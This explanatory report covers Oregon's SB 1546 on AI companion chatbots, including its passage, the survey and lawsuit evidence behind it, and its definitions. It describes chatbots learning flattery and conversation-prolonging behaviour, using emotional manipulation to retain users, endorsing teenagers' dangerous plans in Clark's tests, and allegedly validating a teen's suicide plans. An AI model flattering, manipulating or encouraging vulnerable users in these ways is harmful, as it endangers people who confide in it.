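# What Oregon's SB 1546 requires of AI companion chatbot operators

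## What the law is and how it was passed

Oregon Senate Bill 1546 (SB 1546) is a law on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a lasting, human-like relationship with the user. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to operators, the people or companies that control an AI companion or make one available to users in Oregon. An operator must clearly tell users that they are talking to software whenever a reasonable person would believe they were talking to a human. It must also have a published procedure for detecting messages about suicide or self-harm and responding with a referral to a crisis line. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must provide further protections, including reminders to take breaks and limits on romantic or manipulative messages. Operators must publish the number of crisis referrals they made once a year. Anyone injured by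 a violation can sue the operator.

The final text of the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is three pages long and has two sections. Section 1 contains the definitions and all of the duties, which cover notice, protocol, minors and the annual report, in that order. Section 2 creates a right to sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Act gives no state agency the power to write rules or bring cases under it, so settling what its undefined terms mean will fall mostly to judges in private lawsuits. *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, a summary by the law firm Miller Nash, notes that the Act treats chatbots mainly as a matter of consumer protection and public health, while laws of this kind more commonly start from privacy.

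### Companion chatbots and crisis lines

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to plausibly continue the text it receives. A company can turn such a model into a companion by giving it a persona. Before the conversation begins, the company adds instructions that the user does not see. These supply a name, a history and a manner of speaking, and the model replies in that character.

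A language model normally retains nothing between sessions, so the company's software stores facts from earlier chats (a pet's name, an exam on Tuesday, a quarrel with a parent) and gives the model the relevant ones when the user returns. The chatbot can then ask how the exam went, much as a friend would, which makes the character seem to last from one chat to the next.

When a company trains a chatbot on user feedback, people rate or compare replies, and the company adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more likely. Since people often prefer to hear that they are right, this can produce a chatbot that flatters its users and seldom contradicts them, which researchers call sycophancy. If the company also rewards replies that keep people chatting, the model can learn to prolong conversations.

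Hart (2026), in *SB 1546 A Staff Measure Summary*, told senators that chatbots are generally designed to communicate like a friend or confidant, which may lead some users, especially children and teenagers, to trust and form relationships with them. Mandy McLean, an independent researcher who testified for the bill, told lawmakers that social media captured people's attention, but AI systems "engage the human attachment system" (Willamette Week, *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon*, 2026). Because general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can also have a memory and a warm manner, the Act defines an AI companion partly by how it behaves with users and not by how a company markets it.

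Much of the Act concerns what must happen when a user of such a system brings up suicide. It distinguishes suicidal ideation, which is thinking about suicide, from intent, which is meaning to act on those thoughts. A person can think about suicide for a long time without intending to act, and someone who does intend to act may not say so. The Act covers both ideation and intent, and it applies the same terms to self-harm.

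In all of these cases, the AI companion must refer the user to 988, the US national suicide and crisis lifeline, available by phone, text or online chat. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the AI companion may instead refer them to a youthline, a peer-support service for young people that the American Association for Suicidology has accredited.

### The California model

The proposal came from Lines for Life, a Portland nonprofit that runs crisis lines and works on suicide prevention and substance abuse. Its services include YouthLine, where trained teenage volunteers answer calls, texts and chats from other teenagers. In a radio interview published as *Oregon lawmakers among the first to pass protections for kids using chatbots* (Frost, 2026), Sen. Lisa Reynolds, a Portland Democrat and pediatrician, said she had been hearing from patients about manipulative chatbots and had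 read about a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. She talked to Dwight Holton, the head of Lines for Life, who brought her a bill that California had passed the year before.

Most people who contact YouthLine do so electronically, and Holton told lawmakers that every day its volunteers have to convince someone in crisis that they are not AI. His organisation, Lines for Life, itself uses AI to give feedback on calls and to play the caller in training, Willamette Week reported, and Holton said he could not have told one of these practice conversations from a real one. Lines for Life also has a practical interest in the law. Reynolds discussed with the organisation whether YouthLine could be among the services that chatbots offer to users, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon looks to regulate AI chatbots* (2026).

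The California bill was SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, which compares the three West Coast laws, shows that Oregon kept much of it. Both states require a notice when a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, a protocol with crisis referrals, a reminder to minors every three hours, and yearly reporting. Both also give a right to sue for $1,000 per violation.

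Oregon's changes mostly add to the operator's duties. California's protections for minors apply only when the operator actually knows that the user is a minor, while Oregon's also apply when the operator has reason to believe it. Oregon also requires further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, and it restricts simulated emotional dependence and reward systems in conversations with minors. Oregon dropped California's warning that chatbots may not suit some minors, and its definition of the products covered is narrower and closer to New York's.

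California has since tightened its own rules with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine, including Oregon's, were due to take effect in 2027.

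### Amendments and bargaining

The Senate's interim committee on early childhood and behavioral health requested SB 1546, which had no named chief sponsor. The Senate received it on February 2, 2026, at the start of a short session. In practice, Reynolds led the work on the bill. She chaired the Senate Committee on Early Childhood and Behavioral Health, where it went first, and later presented it on the Senate floor. Her office worked on the text with Lines for Life and the Transparency Coalition, an AI policy advocacy group. The coalition's Jai Jaisimha testified to the committee at an informational meeting on February 3, and a public hearing followed two days later.

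On the morning of February 12, the committee adopted a set of amendments by 5 votes to 0, then unanimously reopened that decision before the meeting ended, according to the session log from the Oregon Legislature (2026). The log does not include a reason. At a second session that day, the committee adopted a different set of amendments, which replaced all of section 1, and sent the bill to the Senate floor.

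By then the technology industry was taking part through TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Reynolds had decided to involve TechNet early. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the group largely supported the bill but objected that Oregon might require notices more often than other states did. When states' rules differ, a company that runs one product across the country has to vary it by state or follow the strictest rule everywhere. The Future of Privacy Forum expects some companies to do the latter. Legislators amended the bill to bring its notices into line with other states' laws.

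Reynolds told Frost's programme that her side and TechNet sent many versions back and forth, and that "we got them to neutral". Reynolds was the bill's main advocate, but the written testimony is consistent with her account. FastDemocracy's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* lists many supportive statements, two neutral ones and none in opposition.

TechNet did not get everything its members might have wanted. Its regional director, Rose Feliciano, had asked for clear definitions and requirements. After the bill passed, Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that advises businesses, still warned of its "ambiguous and undefined terms" in *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026). The amendments also left the right to sue intact. The Senate committee's amendment replaced only section 1, and the later House amendment changed only the protocol,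 according to Nieubuurt's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* (2026). Reynolds thought the right to sue set Oregon's bill apart from those of other states, although California's law already included one.

The duties in the final law differ from those in the bill as introduced. Some law-firm summaries, including Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546*, describe the introduced version in places instead of the final law.

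### Votes and signature

The bill went from introduction to final passage in 31 days. Legislators voted on it five times, twice in committee and three times on the floor.

| Date (2026) | Body | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 | Senate Committee on Early Childhood and Behavioral Health | 4 | 1 |
| February 19 | Senate | 26 | 1 |
| February 26 | House Committee on Behavioral Health | 8 | 0 |
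| March 4 | House | 52 | 0 |
| March 5 | Senate, accepting the House's changes | 28 | 2 |

The House amended the bill, so the Senate had to vote on it again. The Senate passed the amended bill on March 5, according to the enrolled text, and Duball's *State of the states* reports the vote as 28 to 2. Many accounts, including the session summary from Lines for Life (2026), give the Senate's earlier vote of 26 to 1, which was on the bill before the House amended it.

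Members of both parties supported the bill in both chambers. In the House, Rep. April Dobson presented the bill and argued that Oregon should not repeat with AI the mistakes it had made with social media. Rep. Hai Pham, who chaired the House committee, said that AI companions should never replace real care. Both statements appear in the Oregon Legislature's press release *Legislature Acts on Mounting Concerns Over AI and Youth Mental Health* (2026).

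Two senators opposed the bill. Diane Linthicum cast the only no vote in the Senate committee. She had spoken during the morning session on February 12, but the written log lists only speakers and votes, not arguments. Noah Robinson, a Republican from Cave Junction, cast the only no vote on the Senate floor on February 19, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Oregon Legislature Passes First AI Chatbot Safety Law of 2026* (2026). Linthicum and Robinson are the two senators missing from FastDemocracy's list of yes votes on March 5.

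There is little evidence of Robinson's reasons. Tech Jack Solutions reported that he backed the bill's aim but worried about legislating on a technology that changes quickly. Skila AI's *Oregon Just Gave You the Right to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes him as adding that the industry would probably do much of this on its own. Both sites wrongly state that operators must report to the Oregon Health Authority, so their accounts of his reasons may also be unreliable.

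Reynolds had already answered this objection while the bill was in the Senate. She told Jefferson Public Radio that social media companies could have made choices that kept children safe, but instead worked to keep users looking at their content for as long as possible. She did not want to wait and see whether AI companies would behave differently. She and Robinson therefore disagree about how far companies will restrain themselves when longer conversations are good for business, and about whether a statute written in 2026 will still fit the products available a few years later.

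Governor Tina Kotek signed the bill on March 31, 2026. Washington's governor had signed a similar bill, HB 2225, the week before, and *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) counts Oregon's as the second chatbot law of the year. The bill's chapter number, 85, and effective date, January 1, 2027, entered the legislative record on April 6. Duball explained that this is the default date under Oregon law, which applied because legislators had not chosen one.

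Kotek celebrated SB 1546 and four bills on the behavioral health workforce at a public ceremony on May 7 at the University of Oregon's Ballmer Institute in Portland. The Oregon Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Kotek Signs Bills to Strengthen Oregon’s Behavioral Health Workforce*, reads as though she signed all five that day. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) correctly calls the signing ceremonial, since SB 1546 had already been law for more than five weeks.

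## Why legislators connected chatbots with harm

The argument behind SB 1546 starts from the claims that young people use chatbots for emotional support, that some become attached to the chatbot, and that some tell it they are thinking about suicide. The remaining claims are that chatbots sometimes answer such messages badly and that bad answers contribute to self-harm and death. The evidence is strong for the claims about use and much weaker for the claim about deaths, but legislators seldom made that distinction. In the Oregon Legislature press release on the House vote, Rep. Rob Nosse, a Portland Democrat, stated as fact that AI chatbots "are contributing to teen depression and suicide".

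Senators heard much of the evidence at the informational meeting on February 3, 2026, which the Oregon Legislature's *Agenda* (2026) reserved for invited speakers. The Oregon Legislature's meeting log (2026) lists six of them, including McLean, Jaisimha and Holton. Mitch Prinstein, chief science advisor of the American Psychological Association, spoke first. Willamette Week reported that he asked senators to imagine that a five-year-old's teddy bear could talk, knew the child's name and told the child what to do. Reynolds replied that "we're all pretty much horrified here". Prinstein's example explains why a talking toy might influence a small child, but it has little bearing on the teenagers whose deaths prompted the bill.

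The industry had less time. Peter Brown of TechNet was the only industry speaker at the House committee's February 24 hearing, and he spoke for about a minute and a half, according to the log (Oregon Legislature, 2026).

### Use for emotional support

McLean (2026) presented the fullest case for the bill in *Written Testimony*. To show how widely teenagers use AI companions, she relied mainly on a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies how children use media and technology. In spring 2025, its researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. They defined AI companions as systems that teenagers talk to for company or emotional support, excluding tools used mainly for homework or information. 72% of the teenagers had used a companion at least once, and McLean's slides put the share of regular users at 52%.

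The 72% includes teenagers who had tried an AI companion only once, although Jefferson Public Radio described it as the share of teenagers "using AI companions". The survey counted teenagers as regular users if they talked to a companion at least a few times a month. About one in eight teenagers surveyed had sought emotional or mental health support from an AI system.

McBain and colleagues, whose 2025 research letter McLean also cited, found about the same share. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had used generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1% said yes. Nearly two-thirds of that group, or a little under 9% of everyone surveyed, did so at least monthly. More than 90% of those who had sought advice called it somewhat or very helpful, though their ratings don't show whether the advice was sound. McLean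 told senators that the high ratings were not reassuring, because people come back to a product they find helpful, including when they are in distress.

Materials given to legislators cited two other surveys. *SB 1546 Staff Measure Summary* (Hart, 2026) cited an October 2025 poll of young adults by Harvard Business Review, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation. *Support for SB 1546 A* (Donley, 2026), testimony for the advocacy group Oregon Consumer Justice, cited a Pew Research Center survey of teenagers.

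| Survey | People questioned | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | 72% had ever used an AI companion; 52% used one regularly; about one in eight had sought emotional support from AI |
| McBain and colleagues | US residents aged 12 to 21 | 13.1% had asked generative AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous |
| Harvard Business Review, Gallup and Walton | US young adults | Three in four had used a chatbot in the past month; about a third sought help with their personal life; one in four used one "as a friend"; one in ten as a romantic partner |
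| Pew Research Center | US teenagers | About two-thirds used chatbots; nearly three in ten did so daily |

The results differ largely because the surveys used different questions. The Pew figures cover any use of a chatbot, including for schoolwork. The Harvard Business Review figure of about a third includes advice on relationships and life decisions, which people often want when they are not in distress. That poll also covered young adults, most of whom are too old for the Act's protections for minors, and Hart's summary gives no sample size. All four surveys rely on self-reports.

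Even so, the lowest of these estimates represents millions of young Americans. The legislators' best-supported claim is that young people use chatbots for emotional support.

### Attachment

McLean's main concern was attachment, the bond through which a child learns what to expect from other people. In the developmental research she cited, even good caregivers sometimes miss cues or get distracted. The child becomes upset, and the caregiver comes back. By going through this many times, children learn to manage their feelings and to trust that a relationship can survive a disappointment. A companion chatbot is always available and rarely disagrees, so a child who relies on one gets little of this practice. McLean argued that this would remain a problem even if companies removed every harmful message.

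This is a prediction from theory. McLean cited no long-term study of children who use AI companions, and she acknowledged that such data would take years to collect.

Jai Jaisimha's slides, *Chatbot Companions* (2026), describe how companies encourage attachment through memory, flattery, false human details, such as an apology for having been at dinner, and displays of distress that keep the user talking. The slides cite no studies for this list, but De Freitas and colleagues have documented similar emotional appeals when users say goodbye.

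McLean had also tested Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. In July 2025 she opened an account and gave her age as 18. The first character it recommended had nearly 600,000 previous interactions and became romantic and possessive within minutes. She then opened a second account with a birthdate that made her 13, and could reach all but one of the same characters. After she closed the conversations, the service sent her notifications such as "Can't sleep?". Her tests show that the company's age limits were easy to get around in mid-2025, but not how often teenagers have such conversations. Character.AI has since restricted minors' access.

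The best evidence that people become attached to chatbots comes from adults who lost one. When the companion app Replika abruptly removed its intimate and romantic features, many users reported grief and anxiety, according to a Harvard Business School working paper that McLean cited. Because the company made the change for everyone at once, the researchers could observe its effects without relying on users who had chosen to leave. OpenAI drew a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced its GPT-4o model with the less flattering GPT-5. Some users said they had lost a friend or partner, and OpenAI restored access to the old model within days.

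Both episodes involved mainly adults, and neither shows that the attachment had done harm before it was broken off. For evidence about children, McLean relied on clinicians. More than 1,000 mental health professionals had signed an open letter she co-wrote calling for safeguards for minors, and hundreds added comments. A professor of psychiatry in New York wrote of having "seen immense damage emotionally from these tools". Other commenters warned of future harm. A social worker in Pittsburgh described anxious teenagers drawn to gaming and social media, and feared that these relationships "could easily turn into AI relationships".

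McLean told senators that the professionals had independently described similar patterns. But they had all responded to a letter that already set out the concern, so their agreement is weaker evidence than she suggested. She conceded that clinicians see an unrepresentative group of patients and that their observations cannot establish causation.

Another difficulty is that lonely people may seek out companions. McLean cited a study by Kim and colleagues in which adolescents who preferred a friend-like chatbot also reported more stress and weaker relationships with family and peers. This could be because companions isolate teenagers, because isolated teenagers like companions, or both. Similarly, a survey that finds heavy users are lonelier than other people cannot show that the chatbot made them lonely.

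### Telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts

Legislators heard individual accounts of young people confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, but no estimate of how many do so. A New York social worker with 30 years' experience in suicide prevention, who signed McLean's letter, wrote that "kids are turning to chatbots instead of suicide crisis hotlines". Reynolds pointed to Adam Raine, who had told ChatGPT what he kept from his family and friends.

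In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so this amounted to more than a million people a week. The estimate covers all ages and depends on OpenAI's own system for detecting such messages, which will miss some and wrongly flag others. It does not show how many of these people got better or worse after the conversation.

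The Act's requirement to refer people who write such messages to a crisis line does not depend on proof that chatbots cause suicide. These people may well have had the same thoughts without a chatbot, which weakens the case for blaming the chatbot, but a referral could still help them. Holton told Willamette Week that the bill tries to turn "a moment of crisis" into a moment of intervention.

### How chatbots answer troubled teenagers

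Researchers can test a chatbot's answers by writing to it as a teenager would. McLean cited a study by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark of ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) covered two general-purpose chatbots, two companions, two role-playing characters and four products sold as mental health support.

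Clark played three fictional patients: a depressed 15-year-old girl who had stopped going to school, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode, and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law. Each patient asked each of ten chatbots to support two bad ideas, for a total of 60 tests. The conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position. He counted an endorsement only when a chatbot explicitly supported the idea.

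| The teenager's idea | Chatbots that endorsed it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact | 9 |
| Drop out of high school | 4 |
| "Cross over" to join her AI friends in eternity | 3 |
| Date a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| Bring a knife to school for protection | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

Clark reported 19 endorsements in 60 tests, or 32%, the figure McLean gave senators. The counts in this table add up to 20, as do the article's separate counts for each chatbot. The extra endorsement seems to come from the two companions, Nomi and Replika. Clark wrote that they averaged 3.5 endorsements each, but their individual counts, five and three, average four. By either average, they did worse than the other eight chatbots, which averaged 1.5, though two products are too few to represent all companions.

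Nearly half of the endorsements were for the depressed girl's wish to spend a month alone in her room. Without that idea, the chatbots endorsed 11 of 50, or 22%. Supporting her plan is a mistake, but a different kind of mistake from encouraging suicide.

The idea most relevant to the Act was the girl's wish to join her AI friends in eternity, which Clark intended as a euphemism for suicide. Three of the ten chatbots supported it, apparently without understanding what she meant, though all ten responded immediately when a teenager mentioned suicide explicitly. The danger in these tests was therefore mostly in how chatbots handled indirect messages. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, likewise told Jefferson Public Radio that chatbots "consistently miss subtle warning signs" that a parent or friend would catch.

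Clark called his study a small pilot. He chose the chatbots for convenience, wrote difficult scenarios and did not test human therapists on the same scenarios for comparison. Companies have replaced many of their models since 2025. Still, the study shows that several products on sale at the time would support a dangerous plan if a teenager pressed them. Brewster and colleagues, McLean's other main source, found that companions handled simulated health crises appropriately about 22% of the time, compared with 83% for general-purpose chatbots.

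Jaisimha offered a partial explanation for such failures in his slides, arguing that a chatbot's answer depends heavily on how the user phrases the question. In his example, if someone asks why a football team is playing badly while it is winning 30-7, the chatbot will list the team's weaknesses instead of pointing out the score. He overstated this, since current chatbots often correct a false premise, and the ones Clark tested refused to endorse cocaine. But several of them endorsed other ideas after raising concerns and then dropping them when Clark pressed.

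### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida that October.

Garcia alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that her lawsuit included Google because of its ties to Character.AI. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google, which rehired them in August 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Lawyers for the families argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology while at Google.

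In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle that case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. One of the other cases involved a 17-year-old whose chatbot had allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The court filings included neither the settlement terms nor an admission of liability, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Character.AI declined to comment on the settlement. In October 2025, it had announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters and introduce a new age-checking system.

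The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April, and there have been no prominent reports of the case reopening. Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. Harrison Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and trouble earning revenue.

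Supporters of the Oregon bill sometimes stated unproven allegations as fact. In the radio interview that Frost's article reproduces, Kristin Bride, who also testified to the House committee, said that the chatbot had "actually encouraged him to ultimately end his life". Garcia alleged this, but no court has confirmed it. Bride campaigns for children's online safety because of the death of her own son, Carson, which did not involve a chatbot. He died by suicide in 2020 after classmates bullied him through anonymous messaging apps.

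### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later talked to it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

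The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, validated his plans and offered to draft a suicide note. They blame the product's design. They allege that OpenAI instructed the chatbot to "assume best intentions", and that the instruction overrode its safety procedure when a user expressed a wish to self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

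Maria Raine, a therapist, told a California Senate committee that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide to her son Adam almost 1,300 times, about six times as often as he did. Wolffe's *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death* also reports that Raine believes he would not have become suicidal without it. Chat records can establish how often each side mentioned suicide, but they cannot by themselves show what Adam would have done without the chatbot. The count also includes any messages that urged him to get help.

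OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, the company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published plans to improve how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and to make emergency services easier to reach. The central dispute is whether the conversations created a risk or worsened an existing one, and whether a safer design would have prevented his death.

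On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes the Raine case. Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share, but it does not decide who is right. By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August the court approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether ChatGPT contributed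 to Adam's death.

Reynolds, who gave this case as a reason for the bill, said in the same radio interview as Bride that ChatGPT had "actually encouraged Adam to keep his views private". She did not mention that this was an allegation. Jaisimha's slides do attribute their account of the case to the lawsuit. But he took that account from a Fox News report and put it under the question of how ChatGPT could "coach" a teenager's suicide, which assumes that it did. No court had made findings in the case.

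More governments have since made similar claims. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of illegal practices. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated their actions, share the same lawyers, and filed complaints containing long identical passages. The complaints therefore did not come from eight independent investigations.

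### Evidence for and against a causal link

In the most relevant experiment McLean cited, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 adults for four weeks in 2025. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence. McLean told senators that the study showed emotionally responsive AI "can intensify dependence rather than reduce loneliness".

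The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Lonelier people may have talked more, so the result does not show that heavy use causes loneliness. The study also did not measure deaths or suicide attempts. The result is a good reason to study heavy use further, especially in teenagers, whom the experiment left out.

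Other research has found benefits. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combined studies of adolescents and young adults and found small to moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and stress. Effects were larger when researchers compared the chatbot with written information. Chatbots that reminded people to come back were better at changing health behavior. This complicates the argument about engagement, because reminders that keep patients in a useful program resemble those that keep lonely teenagers talking to a companion.

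Most of this evidence concerns chatbots that researchers or health companies built to treat a problem. In 2025, for example, Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. About half used one such chatbot, and their symptoms improved more than those of the people on a waiting list. The review *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)* found that most such tools for young people were used alongside human care or under supervision. Some brought short-term improvements, but it was uncertain whether these lasted. Results for supervised treatment may not apply to a romantic character on a companion app.

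There is also some evidence of benefit from companions themselves. In 2024 Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students had chosen to use the app, and the survey had no comparison group. Their accounts have much the same weakness as the lawsuits, because in both, people credit or blame a chatbot without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

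A lawsuit can establish a good deal about one death, because lawyers can obtain the full conversations and internal company documents, question witnesses and ask a jury whether the product was a cause. But a collection of lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots cause harm. Families sue when they find the messages, suspect the chatbot and can get a lawyer, and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. Two dozen cases might represent nearly all such deaths or only a small fraction.

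Surveys of how many teenagers use AI companions cannot show whether they cause harm. If 72% of teenagers have tried an AI companion, about 72% of teenagers who die by suicide would have tried one even if companions had no effect. To show an effect, researchers would need to compare similar teenagers who differ in their use, preferably measuring their mental health before they start using companions. A survey that questions everyone only once cannot show whether companion use or poor mental health came first.

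Trials can deal with this problem for loneliness or depression, but not easily for suicide, because deaths are rare. Among Americans aged 15 to 19, roughly 10 in 100,000 die by suicide each year. In a four-week trial with 1,000 of them, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.008, so even a doubling of the risk would almost certainly go undetected. Researchers can study suicidal thoughts and attempts, which are more common, but they would still need large groups and long follow-up. They also could not ethically assign teenagers to a chatbot they believed to be dangerous.

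McLean argued that legislators should not wait, because clinicians have often noticed public health problems before researchers could measure them and children are using these products now. This is a reasonable argument for inexpensive precautions, but it doesn't establish which ones would work. Linda Charmaraman, who runs a research lab on young people and media at Wellesley College, told Jefferson Public Radio that she supported notices about the technology's limits. She preferred teaching children about AI from an early age to banning its use.

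Companies hold much of the information that would help answer the question, including how long minors talk to their chatbots and what happens after a message about suicide. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Hart described the inquiry to senators before their first meeting on the bill. The agency issued the orders under its power to study an industry, and they were not a finding that any of the seven had caused harm or broken the law.

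## Which products and companies the law covers

A company has duties under SB 1546 only if its product is an AI companion or a platform for one. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* (2026) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship or companionship with a user, whether platonic, intimate or romantic. The system must do this by all of the following means:

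- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, to personalize the chat and keep the user engaged
- asking unprompted questions that suggest or concern emotional topics
- keeping up a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user

The Act is not yet in effect, so no court has applied this definition to a product.

### What the definition requires

The words "designed to simulate" make the product's purpose part of the test. Software that nobody built for companionship does not become an AI companion just because people grow attached to it. Selling a chatbot as an assistant does not exempt it if the company built it to act as a friend. In a lawsuit, evidence of design would probably include the hidden instructions that set the chatbot's character, the company's training goals, and internal documents. The Act does not specify whether companionship must be the product's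 main purpose or can be one of several.

The definition also contains a grammatical slip. It covers a system that uses AI or emotion-recognizing algorithms "that are designed" to simulate a relationship, and the plural "are" makes the phrase describe the technology instead of the system. Baker Botts replaced "are" with "is" in brackets when it quoted the definition. Under the literal wording, a company could argue that its product is exempt because its language model was built for general use and only the app around it was built for companionship. The argument is weak, because it would exempt nearly every companion app that runs on a general-purpose model.

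The requirement most open to dispute is that the chatbot's emotional questions be "unprompted or unsolicited" and not "direct responses to user input". Most chatbots write only after the user does. If a teenager types that she failed an exam and the chatbot asks how she feels about it, a company could call that a direct response. A notification the next morning asking whether she is still upset is plainly unprompted. The "Can't sleep?" messages that McLean received from Character.AI are similar to that notification, although a court would have to decide whether sleep is an emotional topic.

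The Act covers a product only if it uses all three means, so a company could take a romantic chatbot outside the Act by stopping it from asking unprompted emotional questions. That would remove one of the behaviors that worried legislators, but users would also lose the Act's crisis referrals and protections for minors, even if they remained just as attached to the chatbot.

### How the definition narrowed

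The bill as introduced in the Oregon Legislature covered far more. A product needed only one of four capabilities:

- imitating conversation in an adaptive, human-like way that met some users' social needs
- using records of earlier chats to give an appearance of continuity
- keeping up a human-like personality as circumstances changed
- producing output that could influence a person's behavior or a physical or virtual environment

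The last of these would have covered almost any chatbot, since it did not require memory, a personality or personal conversation. A recipe chatbot, for example, would have qualified because it influences behavior when it persuades someone to add more salt.

Reynolds requested two rewrites. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill 1546* (2026) of February 11 introduced the present definition but joined the three means with "or", so a product that used memory alone to simulate a relationship would have met it. The February 12 version, also titled *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill 1546* (2026), changed "or" to "and", and the final law kept the change.

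The new wording closely follows the definition in New York's earlier law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, which also requires memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, call New York's definition behavior-based because it depends on how the product interacts with people. They distinguish it from capability-based definitions, which depend on what a product can do, and intent-based ones, which depend on what its developer designed or marketed it for. The word "designed" adds an element of intent to both Oregon's and New York's definitions.

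California and Washington define companion chatbots by their capabilities. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) also requires the ability to sustain a relationship, but not the ability to meet social needs. Neither state requires the developer to have intended companionship. Washington's bill seems to have shifted from a behavior-based definition to a capability-based one, the reverse of Oregon's change, since Gluck and Fryc listed it as behavior-based in February 2026, before it passed.

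| Law | What makes a product a companion | Exemption for business tools | Exemption for voice devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, as introduced | Any one of four capabilities | Operates solely for listed purposes | Only if the device has none of the four capabilities |
| Oregon, final | Designed to simulate a relationship by all three means | Operates solely for purposes on a longer list | No condition about relationships or emotions |
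| New York | Almost the same as Oregon's final text | Solely customer service or internal use, or primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help | None |
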